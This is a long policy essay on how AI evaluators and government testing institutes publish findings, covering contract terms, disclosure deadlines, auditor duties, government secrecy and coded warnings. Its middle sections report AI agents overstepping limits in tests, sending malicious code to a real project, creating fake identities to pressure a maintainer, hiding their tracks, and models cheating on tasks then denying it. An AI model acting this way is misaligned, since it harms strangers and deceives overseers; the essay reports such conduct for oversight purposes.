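Charnock and colleagues discuss an exit clause that would undo much of this. It would let the developer block all the findings, so the public would learn only the purpose and dates of the assessment. The clause might persuade a nervous company to take part. But a company would have most reason to use it when the findings were worst, and Charnock and colleagues say that guarantees against blocking publication are a priority. An exit clause is defensible for a first trial of a new kind of test, provided the evaluator may also disclose that the developer used it.

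### The next contract

Even an evaluator whose contract fully protects its right to publish may hesitate if a harsh report could lose it the next job. Brundage and colleagues want payment never to depend on an audit's results, but they consider this insufficient because an auditor may still believe that future work or access depends on pleasing the client. They also want to keep auditors from relying heavily on any one client. Other professions treat it as a warning sign when one client provides 10 or 15 percent of a firm's annual fees, but Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors could stay below that level with so few leading developers to audit. They call for progress by the end of 2026 toward payment that does not come directly from the audited company.

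In September 2026 Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture said that each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for independent evaluation. But Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are still no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they report, and no settled way to fund them. A firm that has invested that much alongside a client has a lot to lose by offending it.

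Both papers also recommend legal protection for evaluators. A contract could include a safe harbor, a promise by the developer not to sue over honest work within the agreed limits. Brundage and colleagues would extend this to technical retaliation, such as suspending a researcher's account, and point out that developers could promise it now without waiting for a law. Charnock and colleagues would preserve individual evaluators' right to report serious dangers to the authorities, and protect them from their own employer as well as the developer. An evaluation firm that wants to keep a client has reason to keep a worried employee quiet.

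### Software flaws and the fixed deadline

Security researchers who find flaws in software have a long-established way to publish them without the maker's permission. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the researcher reports the flaw privately and sets a publication date. The maker has until then to repair the flaw, and the researcher publishes on that date whether or not a repair exists.

The length of the wait varies. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has handled such reports since 1988, normally allows 45 days. Project Zero, a Google security research team, allows 90 days, with up to 14 more if a repair is nearly ready. If the maker meets the deadline, the team usually holds back the technical details for another 30 days so users can install the repair. Project Zero allows only seven days for a flaw that attackers are already using.

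The deadline seems to work. Of 376 flaws that Project Zero reported under its standard deadline from 2019 to 2021, makers had fixed 351 by early 2022. Their average repair time fell from about 80 days to 52 over three years. These are Project Zero's own figures, and other things may have sped up repairs, but makers clearly took the deadline seriously.

In 2025 Project Zero added an earlier step. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it now announces the maker, the product, the date of the report and the date the deadline expires, but no technical details. This is close to a coded warning, except that readers know when they will learn the rest.

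The software researcher doesn't need the maker's consent because they usually study a product that anyone can buy, so the maker has no special access to withdraw. A tester of an unreleased AI model depends on the developer for access, so the tester has to get the deadline into the contract. Outside testers of released AI products are closer to software researchers, but they have had weaker protection. After an October 2024 workshop, Princeton's technology policy center, CITP, reported that general-purpose AI still lacked the reporting systems, legal protections and financial rewards that software security had for outsiders.

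The method also suits some AI dangers better than others. The ChatGPT Agent flaws that OpenAI fixed in a day were ordinary software errors. When a model can explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, there is no single faulty line of code to repair. The developer may be able to block requests, retrain the model or delay its release, but it is less obvious when any of these counts as a fix.

### The auditor's duty under Section 10A

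Auditors of US public companies see confidential accounts, and their clients pay them, so they face much the same pressures as AI evaluators. Since 1995, Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act has told them what to do when they come across signs that a client may have broken the law:

1. The auditor works out whether an illegal act probably occurred. Unless the matter is clearly inconsequential, it informs management and makes sure that the board's audit committee knows.
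2. If the act has a material effect on the company's accounts, and neither management nor the board takes timely and appropriate action, the auditor considers whether this should make it resign or depart from its standard report. If so, it must report its conclusions to the full board.
3. The board then has one business day to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, and send the auditor a copy of the notice.
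4. If the copy does not arrive in time, the auditor must give its report to the SEC by the end of the next business day. Resigning does not release it from this duty.

The company cannot waive any of this by contract, and investors cannot sue the auditor over what it says in such a report. The SEC can fine an auditor that willfully fails to make one. An honest auditor can also tell an angry client that the law left it no choice. A company gains little by looking for a more obliging auditor, because every auditor has the same duty.

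However, the duty covers only illegal acts that matter to the accounts, and the report goes to the SEC, so the public may learn nothing until the SEC acts. Auditors have rarely used it. The SEC had received only about 30 reports by 2003, seven years after the rule took effect. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, made no such report before the company collapsed in 2001. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron as an example of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients.

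An equivalent for AI would need a standard to report against. Lawyers can argue about whether something is an "illegal act", but few laws limit how dangerous a model may be. A law or contract could instead use the developer's own published safety policy. An evaluator that found a model past one of the policy's danger thresholds without the required safeguards would report to the board, then to a named agency if the board did nothing.

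### A model clause

Canada's innovation department has proposed that evaluators should maximize transparency by default, in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*. A contract that started from that default, and borrowed from the software deadline and Section 10A, could be short:

> The tester may publish what it finds and how serious it thinks the danger is, and the developer cannot forbid this. The developer sees the report 30 days before publication. It may correct errors and ask for cuts to protect trade secrets, security or other people's confidential information, but it may not ask for a cut because a finding is unwelcome. If they disagree about a cut, an arbitrator whom both chose before testing began decides within those 30 days. If no decision comes, the tester publishes without the disputed passage. The tester may always say that it left something out, who asked for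 this, and whether its conclusions depend on it. If a detail would help someone cause serious harm, the tester leaves it out for as long as that is true, and tells the developer and a named government body at once. It may wait up to 90 days before naming the model, so that the developer can fix the problem. The developer may not sue the tester, or refuse it this model or the next, because of an honest finding. Nobody gives up a legal right to report danger or crime.

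Suppose a tester discovers that a short series of innocent-looking requests gets a popular chatbot to give accurate help with making a nerve agent. Under item 5, the tester tells the developer and the government that day and says nothing in public. If the developer blocks the method within two weeks, the tester can publicly name the product and report that it found a serious weakness, which the company repaired. The requests stay secret because they may still work on other chatbots.

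Other companies' chatbots may have the same weakness, but nothing in the clause clearly lets the tester warn those companies in confidence. The clause needs another sentence to allow this.

The clause is harder to defend if the developer cannot or will not fix the problem. After 90 days the tester may announce that the chatbot gives dangerous help with chemical weapons, without saying how to obtain it. Some people would then try to get that help. But the developer would have had those 90 days to restrict the product or withdraw it, and would have known the date from the start. Customers and chemical suppliers could also take precautions they would otherwise have had no reason to take.

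If the model's weights are already public, the announcement might do more harm than good. The arbitrator could be allowed to extend the 90 days once, for a stated period, after hearing from the government body. More than one extension would bring back the indefinite secrecy the deadline is meant to prevent. The clause has no effect on classified results.

### Refusal and enforcement

Developers can refuse a tester's terms. Charnock and colleagues worry that a company which volunteers for close inspection takes on legal and reputational risks that its more secretive rivals avoid. Strict terms could therefore drive away the careful companies first. They expect that a route to government in particular may be hard to secure while participation is voluntary. A tester that insists on the whole model clause might get no models to test.

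The company can also withdraw the access it offers. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026). Within days, the skeptical newsletter post *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had over it, and that METR's staff were socially too close to the people they were checking. METR had openly disclosed some of those ties. Its November report shows that a revocable arrangement can still produce some unwelcome findings, but Gyges is right that the arrangement lasts only as long as the company is willing to continue it.

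But refusing can have consequences for a company. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company denies access without a good reason, as financial auditors do, and that governments require audits before buying AI for sensitive uses such as defense and health. Evaluators could also follow the Toronto hospitals and agree on minimum terms that they will all insist on. They could start from the baseline standards published by the AI Evaluator Forum, an association in the field. But there are few qualified evaluators, and a large consulting firm that accepted weaker terms could take much of the work.

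Legislation would do more to change the bargaining between developers and auditors. Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the act. A developer under such a law can no longer refuse every auditor, but it can still choose the one with the most lenient terms unless the law also sets the terms.

Deadlines also need someone to enforce them. Project Zero enforces its own by publishing. The SEC can penalize an auditor that ignores Section 10A. Without either kind of pressure, even a deadline set by Congress may have little effect; the executive branch missed a 180-day deadline for a FISA court opinion. If a developer broke its contract with an evaluator, the evaluator would have to sue, and evaluators are usually far smaller and poorer than the companies they examine.

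An embedded evaluator may not even have their own copy of the evidence. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers could protect their secrets by issuing company laptops, limiting copies taken off the premises and having lawyers review evaluators' notes. These are reasonable precautions against leaks, but if the company cuts off access the day before publication, an evaluator with the right to publish may no longer have the evidence to do so. The arbitrator could prevent this by holding a sealed copy of the evidence from the start.

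The promise not to punish a tester by withholding the next model would be the hardest to enforce. A developer can nearly always give another reason, such as a tight schedule or a government request. Outsiders could not establish why Anthropic left AISI out of testing Mythos 5.1, and an arbitrator might have had little more evidence.

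## What government AI testers publish, and how far developers decide

The case for better publication terms is based on the assumption that developers now have a say in what government testers publish. No public document confirms this for CAISI or AISI. CAISI's reports look much as they would if American developers had a veto, but AISI's do not, since the institute has published damaging findings about named American models, in one case only a day after telling OpenAI about them. Since June 2026, the US government has also imposed considerable secrecy itself.

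### The unpublished agreements

Neither government appears to have published a testing agreement with a leading AI developer, so outsiders have to rely on announcements and official answers.

When CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, NIST added that the center had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the White House's AI Action Plan and directives from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. NIST did not explain what had changed. It said the agreements were for sharing information, getting companies to improve their products voluntarily, and keeping the government informed about AI capabilities and foreign competition, but did not mention informing the public.

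The earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing either, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But an agreement may allow publication without promising it. The agency, the developer or both could decide whether to publish, and when nothing is published, outsiders cannot tell who decided against it.

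AISI's terms are no clearer. In January 2026 a written parliamentary question asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI early access to their models, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the government gave no running commentary on which models AISI was testing or could access, because of "commercial and security sensitivities". AISI aimed to publish results where those sensitivities allowed, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

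Narayan's phrase combines a company's interest with the state's, so it is unclear from it who decides what is published. The sensitivities also seem negotiable, because on 8 July he answered much of the question he had declined to answer in January. He told Parliament that AISI already had early access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, as eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported.

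*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how AISI handled company secrets. Staff worked in separate groups and saw only what they needed. AISI gave separate code names to each main company and each pre-release test. It wanted enough time before a release to check its results and report them to the developer.

AISI also drafted its reports before it received a model. It wrote down the methods, the form of the results and the expected headline statements, and had them reviewed and approved. This makes it harder for anyone to soften a conclusion later. If AISI published these plans, outsiders could also see when a result was missing.

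Secrecy may also keep a developer from learning what government testers have found in its model. AISI wrote that it was still working out how to tell a company about findings with possible national security implications.

### What federal research law protects

The closest thing to public terms in the United States is a statute, section 3710a(c)(7) of title 15 of the US Code. It covers cooperative research and development agreements, contracts under which federal laboratories and companies often work together and share staff, equipment and information. The statute gives different protection to two kinds of information that come out of this work.

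A laboratory must not disclose trade secrets or confidential business information that it got from the company. If the joint research produces information that would have counted as confidential coming from the company, the laboratory may choose to protect it for up to five years, and may exempt it from Freedom of Information requests.

If CAISI tests an unreleased model, it might discover that the model can break into a bank's network. The company supplied the model's design, but CAISI's staff produced the finding. On a plain reading of the statute, the agency may withhold the finding but does not have to. This part of the statute does not require it to ask the developer before publishing, so a developer that wanted a veto would have to negotiate one in the contract.

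The statute may not apply to tests of leading models. NIST described its 2024 arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic as memoranda of understanding, and it did not specify the legal form of the new agreements when it announced them in May 2026. CAISI has signed a cooperative research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit, according to the center's news list on NIST's website.

NIST also used cooperative agreements for the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a research group it announced in November 2023. Those agreements governed joint research by many organizations, so they are weak evidence of what a single developer accepted when it handed over an unreleased model. They are also getting old. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* says the group has since changed its name and broadened its aims to include innovation and investment.

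### More than 40 evaluations and a handful of reports

The institutes' published reports on particular models reveal more than the announcements do. The main ones are below. AISI has also published wider studies, such as its trends report.

| Model | Published by | Date | Special access from the developer | Public release before the report | Main findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five models, identified by colour | AISI | May 2024 | Not stated | Yes | Basic attacks defeated all the safeguards |
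| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded version | AISI and CAISI's predecessor | November 2024 | Yes | Yes, though tested before | Testers got past most safeguards they tried |
| OpenAI o1 | AISI and CAISI's predecessor | December 2024 | Yes | Yes, though tested before | Mostly similar to earlier models |
| DeepSeek models | CAISI | Autumn 2025 | Not needed | Yes | Harshly critical on security and censorship |
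| Kimi K2 Thinking | CAISI | November 2025 or later | Not needed | Yes | Behind leading US models |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | May 2026 | Not needed | Yes | About eight months behind, and weaker than its maker's figures suggested |
| Kimi K3 | AISI and CAISI | July 2026 | Not stated | Yes, but not the weights | Behind US models, with safeguards that did not stop hacking |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI | August 2026 | Yes, with filters switched off | Yes, in other configurations | Agents acted against real people |
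| Mythos 5, follow-up | AISI | October 2026 | Not stated | Yes, in other configurations | The model gave bad reasons for harmful acts |

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, and it and its predecessor had published the five American reports in the first part of the table. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because NIST did not define an evaluation or list the 40, and one report can draw on tests of several models. Some of the tests may have found nothing interesting. Still, the public has seen only a small part of the work, and nothing on the models that NIST described as still unreleased.

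The two reports from 2024 show that a government tester could criticize an American model with its developer's cooperation. The American testers got past most of the safeguards they tested on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and added that research had found the same weakness in other systems. The finding was awkward for Anthropic but easy to accept, since it did not make Claude look worse than its competitors.

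Both reports came out after the developers had released the models. None of the reports in the table gave the public a result on an American model before people could use it. If this pattern continues, the first users of a dangerous model will not hear about the danger in time.

### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

CAISI's most critical reports concern Chinese models, most of them open-weight models that anyone can download. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented cloud chips, so DeepSeek could not withdraw access, and it had no contract with CAISI to enforce.

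CAISI's first DeepSeek report, in autumn 2025, was the harshest. It compared DeepSeek's models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. The most secure DeepSeek model was on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert it from a user's task, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). On politically sensitive questions, DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers as the American models.

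Politics may also explain this choice of subject. Lutnick credited the president's AI Action Plan for the report and announced that "American AI dominates", according to NIST. A Commerce Department body has a reason to publicize the faults of foreign products, whatever its contracts with American companies allow. In its next report, which was milder, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was only modestly better than a DeepSeek model the center had already tested, NIST reported.

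The private evaluator METR helps to separate the two explanations because it does not answer to the commerce secretary. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists eleven entries up to November 2025 and marks each one as a partnership or as having "no company involvement". The eight partnerships are all with OpenAI and Anthropic, and the three entries without company involvement all concern Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen. METR has no political motive, yet it also tested Chinese models independently and American models in cooperation with their developers, probably because it could download the Chinese models but needed help to test the American ones. But METR published eight reports on American models in that time, and politics may help to explain why CAISI published so few.

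CAISI publishes some results for American models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* gives scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini and Anthropic's Opus 4.6. On a set of hacking challenges, GPT-5.5 solved 71 percent, Opus 4.6 solved 46 percent and DeepSeek's model solved about 32 percent. The report also includes results unfavorable to American companies, such as DeepSeek's model beating Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests. But the evaluation compared abilities and costs, and did not test whether the American models' safeguards worked.

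The same report shows how independent testing lets readers check a developer's claims. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro level with American models that were about two months old. CAISI chose its tests in advance, included some that nobody outside could have trained a model on, and found that V4 Pro performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. Readers have no comparable report on an unreleased American model.

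In July the institutes were more guarded about American models. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week after Moonshot released the model and four days before the company's planned deadline for releasing the weights. The testers gave Kimi K3 a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The written results compare that average with 28.5 steps for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models", without naming them.

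The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, which normally requires the developer's help. They reported that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a Chinese model, did not prevent it from attempting attacks. About the American safeguards, they noted only that the public versions have them turned on, so readers could not tell whether those safeguards would have prevented such attempts.

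This would be expected if developers had to approve results that depended on special access, but also if the administration had told CAISI to say less about American models. Press reports the month before described such an instruction. The Kimi K3 report doesn't show which explanation is correct.

### AISI's findings on named American models

AISI's publications are the strongest evidence against a general rule that developers must consent before testers publish. In July 2026, AISI published a test of five leading models for cheating on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked, as Constantin reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026). Developers had limited reason to object, because a fault that every model shares does little harm to any one product. Two weeks later, AISI published findings that were much worse for one company.

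On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. AI agents were supposed to be attacking a simulated network, but one of them, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, had offered malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to press one of them to accept the code. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm outside the test.

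AISI's *Incident Report* named both models involved and gave the number of unsanctioned actions each took. AISI had made 122 runs with seven models, including 43 with Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the 19 unsanctioned actions, Mythos 5 took 17 across nine runs and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run.

The order of events suggests that no developer had much time to object:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
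|---|---|
| 25 July | The unsanctioned actions begin |
| 28 July | AISI detects them and stops the tests within about an hour |
| 3 August | AISI tells OpenAI |
| 4 August | AISI publishes its report, and OpenAI publishes its own account |

MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) confirms the date of AISI's statement. OpenAI's post linked to AISI's, so AISI had not waited for OpenAI to publish first. OpenAI gave more detail about its own model, reporting that GPT-5.6 Sol had reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public, and had made a server containing attack code reachable from the internet. But OpenAI referred to Anthropic only as "another lab", so someone who read only OpenAI's post would not have learned whose model took the other 17 actions.

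AISI told GitHub before publishing, and the two worked together to remove what the agents had left behind. The report does not mention asking either developer for approval, though AISI may have asked, and a company can agree within a day. It is unclear when AISI told Anthropic. But a rule requiring lengthy negotiation over each report would have been hard to follow on this timetable.

The incident was an unusual finding, though. It took place on the public internet, and a stranger had already spotted the malicious code, so AISI could hardly have counted on keeping it secret. AISI was also partly to blame. It had given the agents internet access without telling them what they could not do there, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it had to go out of bounds to succeed. A public body whose tests have targeted strangers owes them an explanation, whatever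 it has promised a developer, but it owes nobody the same explanation for finding, say, that a model's safeguards against weapons questions are weak.

AISI's follow-up is therefore better evidence about ordinary findings. By October the people affected already knew about the incident, and the institute could have published nothing more. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless reported experiments in simulated copies of the original test. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of a simulation. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models had similar problems, but these were particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

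AISI published this serious criticism of a named product the month after Anthropic declined to let it test Mythos 5.1 before release. If Anthropic meant its refusal to discourage criticism, it did not work in this case. AISI (2026) noted that Anthropic had also analysed the episode itself, so the institute's findings were not the only ones available. Neither publication shows whether Anthropic saw a draft of AISI's criticism or could have stopped its publication.

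AISI can also say a lot without naming any developer. On 29 November it wrote to Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, whose office published the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) the next day. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), AISI warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. No developer owns a judgment about the whole field, so a consent clause would be unlikely to cover it. But the prime minister's office could have chosen not to publish the letter.

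### METR's approval clause

METR, a private tester, has disclosed that OpenAI could veto its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. In an opening note on independence, METR (2026) said it had worked under a standard nondisclosure agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams "required review and approval" of the post because the company had shared sensitive information. OpenAI had given METR a version of the model without the usual restrictions, as well as the model's raw reasoning. METR included the same note in its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

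METR had published its report on GPT-5 that August, also after OpenAI's review. When a reader asked about the redactions, Sato, who worked at METR, listed them in a public comment. METR had removed details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had sent to OpenAI on 1 August. Sato said none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions.

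METR kept publishing even though this arrangement required developer consent, with a company's press office among those approving an evaluator's report. An approval clause alone is therefore a poor explanation for CAISI's short list of reports. If CAISI had signed the same clause, it would probably have published more about American models, unless it asked for approval less often or the companies refused more often. METR also depends on published work for its reputation, while a government center can do much of its job by briefing officials.

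A report that OpenAI refused to approve would not be on METR's list, so the list does not prove that the clause is harmless. But readers of the list at least know that the clause exists. NIST's reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 do not state whether any developer reviewed the text, and neither does AISI's incident report. Government testers could add a sentence about this to every report without revealing any trade secrets.

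### A deleted page and a reported order to stop

Governments have their own reasons for secrecy, and in 2026 the US administration began to act on them more openly. Within a week of CAISI's May announcement, the Commerce Department removed the page about its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Rozen reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* that on 11 May the link led to a message that the page could not be found, and later to CAISI's website. The department and the White House did not immediately respond to Reuters, which noticed the change.

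Deleting the page hid very little, because the news had already spread. The reason for the deletion is still unknown and could have been a political disagreement, a company's complaint or a clerical error. The episode shows only that a page stating a basic fact about the testing program could be deleted without explanation.

A more significant report in June, citing several people familiar with the matter, said the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading AI models (Hsiao, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, 2026). The administration has not published any such instruction, but ABC News reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials there had also been asked to report informally to a White House office,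 which raised concerns about the center's independence.

The halt was not complete, since the Kimi K3 assessment came out on 23 July and NIST updated it in August. The instruction may have covered only American models, or officials may have made an exception for a report that showed a Chinese rival trailing. Scale AI's chemistry test results also came out later, but the company published them itself.

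### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

Section 3 of President Trump's June order, Executive Order 14409, lets agencies share the results of the order's classified hacking tests with developers and researchers "as appropriate". It does not provide for sharing them with the public (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

When test results are classified, a developer's consent is not enough to make them public. The company could not publish the assessment on its own authority, whether to advertise a good result or to warn its customers about a bad one.

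The order's voluntary framework would make the government's early access to models subject to confidentiality, intellectual property and "nondisclosure requirements". Developers did not have to negotiate a promise of secrecy in each contract, because the government had itself asked for one covering all of them.

The White House finished the framework in August but would not reveal its contents, although the order classifies only the tests and the threshold. An official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the companies under review, had already helped to shape the framework by commenting on a draft.

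Some of the framework's contents leaked. According to people quoted in Axios' *Scoop*, it covers only closed models with the most advanced capabilities and national security risks, and it does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the government would store the models in high-security environments and keep detailed logs of who used them. These are sensible protections against theft, but they would also make it easier to trace a tester who took a finding to the press.

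At a meeting in early August, the White House did not let even the companies scan or photograph the text, so they had to rely on memory, according to another Axios *Scoop*. The final version had no process for publicly reporting incidents that advanced models cause before release. One source described the definition of a covered model as the government telling industry, "you know what I mean".

Leaving out incident reports was a notable choice that summer. On 21 July, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test. Two weeks later, AISI published its report on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In both cases, the public learned of the danger because the organization running the test chose to reveal it.

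The arrangement resembles the secret law that Wyden and Udall complained about. Anyone can read the executive order, as anyone could read Section 215, but they cannot learn from it which models it covers or what a tester may disclose about them. The comparison is imperfect because the framework is voluntary and does not authorize surveillance. But Congress has to judge whether voluntary testing is enough, and most legislators would have to do so without a public text to debate.

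Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued to obtain the framework (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*), much as the *New York Times* and the ACLU had sued over Section 215. The lawsuit soon led the government to release documents, and by 15 September it had handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, judged that they revealed the framework only "very partly". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House later declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with the nonprofit.

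### Whether developers or governments now hold back more

METR is the only tester for which a developer's right to approve reports is documented. It is reasonable to infer that developers have the same right over CAISI's reports, because the center has published little about American models, its most candid reports concern products it could test without their makers' help, and the public learned from OpenAI about the flaws the center found in ChatGPT Agent. But each of these facts has another possible explanation, and nobody has published the contracts. It is also unknown whether any developer has ever stopped a CAISI or AISI report, and the public would not know of a veto unless someone disclosed it.

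Developers probably don't control everything AISI publishes, since it has twice described how a named Anthropic model attacked strangers. They may still control some of it. AISI is freest to speak about incidents, general trends and models already on the market, and it has published much less about what it finds in a particular model before release. Its main weakness is that a company can decline to supply its next model without needing a contract clause to do so.

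In the United States, the government is now a stronger barrier to publication than developers are. The order to stop publishing doesn't explain why so few reports appeared before May 2026, unless officials gave it long before the press heard of it, so developers or the center's own caution probably mattered more then. Since June, a developer's permission would not be enough to publish a result. CAISI would still need the administration's approval, and someone would have to declassify any result from the classified tests. The contracts might prove just as restrictive if the administration changed its mind, but nobody will find out while the government refuses to allow publication.

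Government secrecy can also leave the public more dependent on developers. OpenAI and Anthropic can still describe what an unclassified government test found in their models, as they did in September 2025. If CAISI publishes nothing, the public has only the developers' account.

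## Whether coded warnings change anything: the record since 2013

An overseer who cannot publish a finding can still issue a coded warning. Wyden, who is still on the Senate intelligence committee, has kept doing so since the leak of June 2013, often enough that journalists call his warnings "the Wyden siren". His record is good, but it is too incomplete to be called perfect. Techdirt's *The Wyden Siren Goes Off Again* did call it "perfect" and claimed that events had proved him right "every single time". A record like that would let anyone who heard a new warning be nearly sure that it was justified.

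### The warnings and what became of them

The table lists his best-known warnings since the leak, including some that were really questions or private requests.

| Warning | What later emerged | Time taken | What brought it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2014: asks the CIA's director whether the federal computer-hacking law applies to the agency | CIA staff had searched computers that Senate investigators were using | About five weeks | Press reports, then a speech by Feinstein |
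| June 2017: asks whether the government can use Section 702 to collect messages it knows are entirely domestic | Apparently no public answer to that question | Unresolved | Nothing yet |
| May 2020: asks whether the government collects web browsing records under Section 215 | One order had covered visits to a single web page from one foreign country | About six months | An official letter, which officials corrected after a newspaper's questions |
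| April 2021, in private: asks for the release of a report on bulk collection by the CIA | The CIA had its own bulk program outside FISA, but the type of data is still secret | Ten months | Partial declassification in February 2022 |
| December 2023: writes that foreign governments demand push notification records from Apple and Google | Apple confirmed it | Same day | The letter itself |
| February 2026: tells the CIA's director of "deep concerns about CIA activities" | Apparently nothing | Unresolved | Nothing yet |
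| March 2026: says the government relies on a secret interpretation of Section 702 | Nothing about its content | Unresolved | Nothing yet |
| April 2026: says the FISA court found "major compliance problems" with Section 702 | The outline, though not the court's opinion | Press reports came first | Reporters and unclassified government talking points |

The 2014 question most closely matches Techdirt's description. Wyden asked about a law without saying why, and within weeks the public learned of a serious dispute between the CIA and the committee. That summer, the agency's inspector general confirmed that CIA staff had improperly accessed the investigators' files.

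In 2017 Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, answered that he knew of no such collection and that it would be illegal. His office later explained that he had been referring to a clause that bars the government from intentionally acquiring a message if it knows at the time that the sender and all recipients are in the United States. Wyden replied that this was not what he had asked. The exchange does not count as a warning that came true, because the public still doesn't know the true answer. Techdirt nonetheless treats it as part of the pattern, and an official who answers a different question does invite suspicion.

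The disclosure of February 2022 was important, but it followed a private request for declassification, so it doesn't show whether coded warnings work. Ten months earlier, Wyden and Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, had written to the intelligence director and the CIA's director. They wanted the public to know that the CIA collected information in bulk under an executive order, without the court supervision that FISA requires, and that the data included information about Americans. The public heard the warning and the confirmation on the same day. The request succeeded only in part, because the CIA kept secret what kind of records it had collected.

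The letter on push notifications, the alerts that apps send to a phone, worked fastest because it was hardly coded. These alerts pass through Apple's or Google's servers, so the companies hold records that can link an app account to a particular device. Wyden's office received a tip in 2022 about government demands for these records, and when his staff asked the companies about it, they replied that the US government did not let them discuss it. Wyden named the companies and the practice, and asked the Justice Department to let them tell their customers. Apple said that now the method was public, it would begin reporting such demands. Wyden could be this specific because he had learned of the practice from the tip and his staff's inquiries, so the committee's secrecy rules did not restrict him as they had in 2011.

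The 2020 answer is a counterexample to another Techdirt claim, that the truth eventually turns out worse than people had imagined. After a close Senate vote on protecting web browsing records, many people feared that the government was collecting them widely. Officials first denied collecting any, then admitted to one narrow order. Wyden was right to ask, and the false first answer was troubling, but the secret was fairly small.

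### Why the record looks better than it is

The public sometimes learns that a warning was right but hardly ever learns that one was wrong. If the secret stays classified, nobody can show publicly that the warning was wrong. If the secret comes out and proves dull, few journalists will write about it, and people will forget the warning. The table also favors warnings that proved right, because it lists ones that people still talk about.

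A warning as vague as "deep concerns about CIA activities" could also fit almost any CIA scandal of the next ten years, so a reader who remembers the phrase will be tempted to match it to the first one that appears.

Later disclosures clearly confirmed Wyden's warnings in three of the eight cases, and in two of those three he supplied the facts himself. Three are unresolved, one is partly confirmed, and one turned out to involve less than people had feared. His warnings before 2013 about phone records and Section 702 also proved accurate. No false alarm has come to light in fifteen years, which is still impressive because the agencies had every reason to expose one if they could do so safely.

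### An old interpretation and a new court opinion

Wyden's 2026 warnings involved two separate secrets about Section 702. One is a legal interpretation that several administrations have relied on for years, and the other is an opinion the FISA court issued on 17 March 2026.

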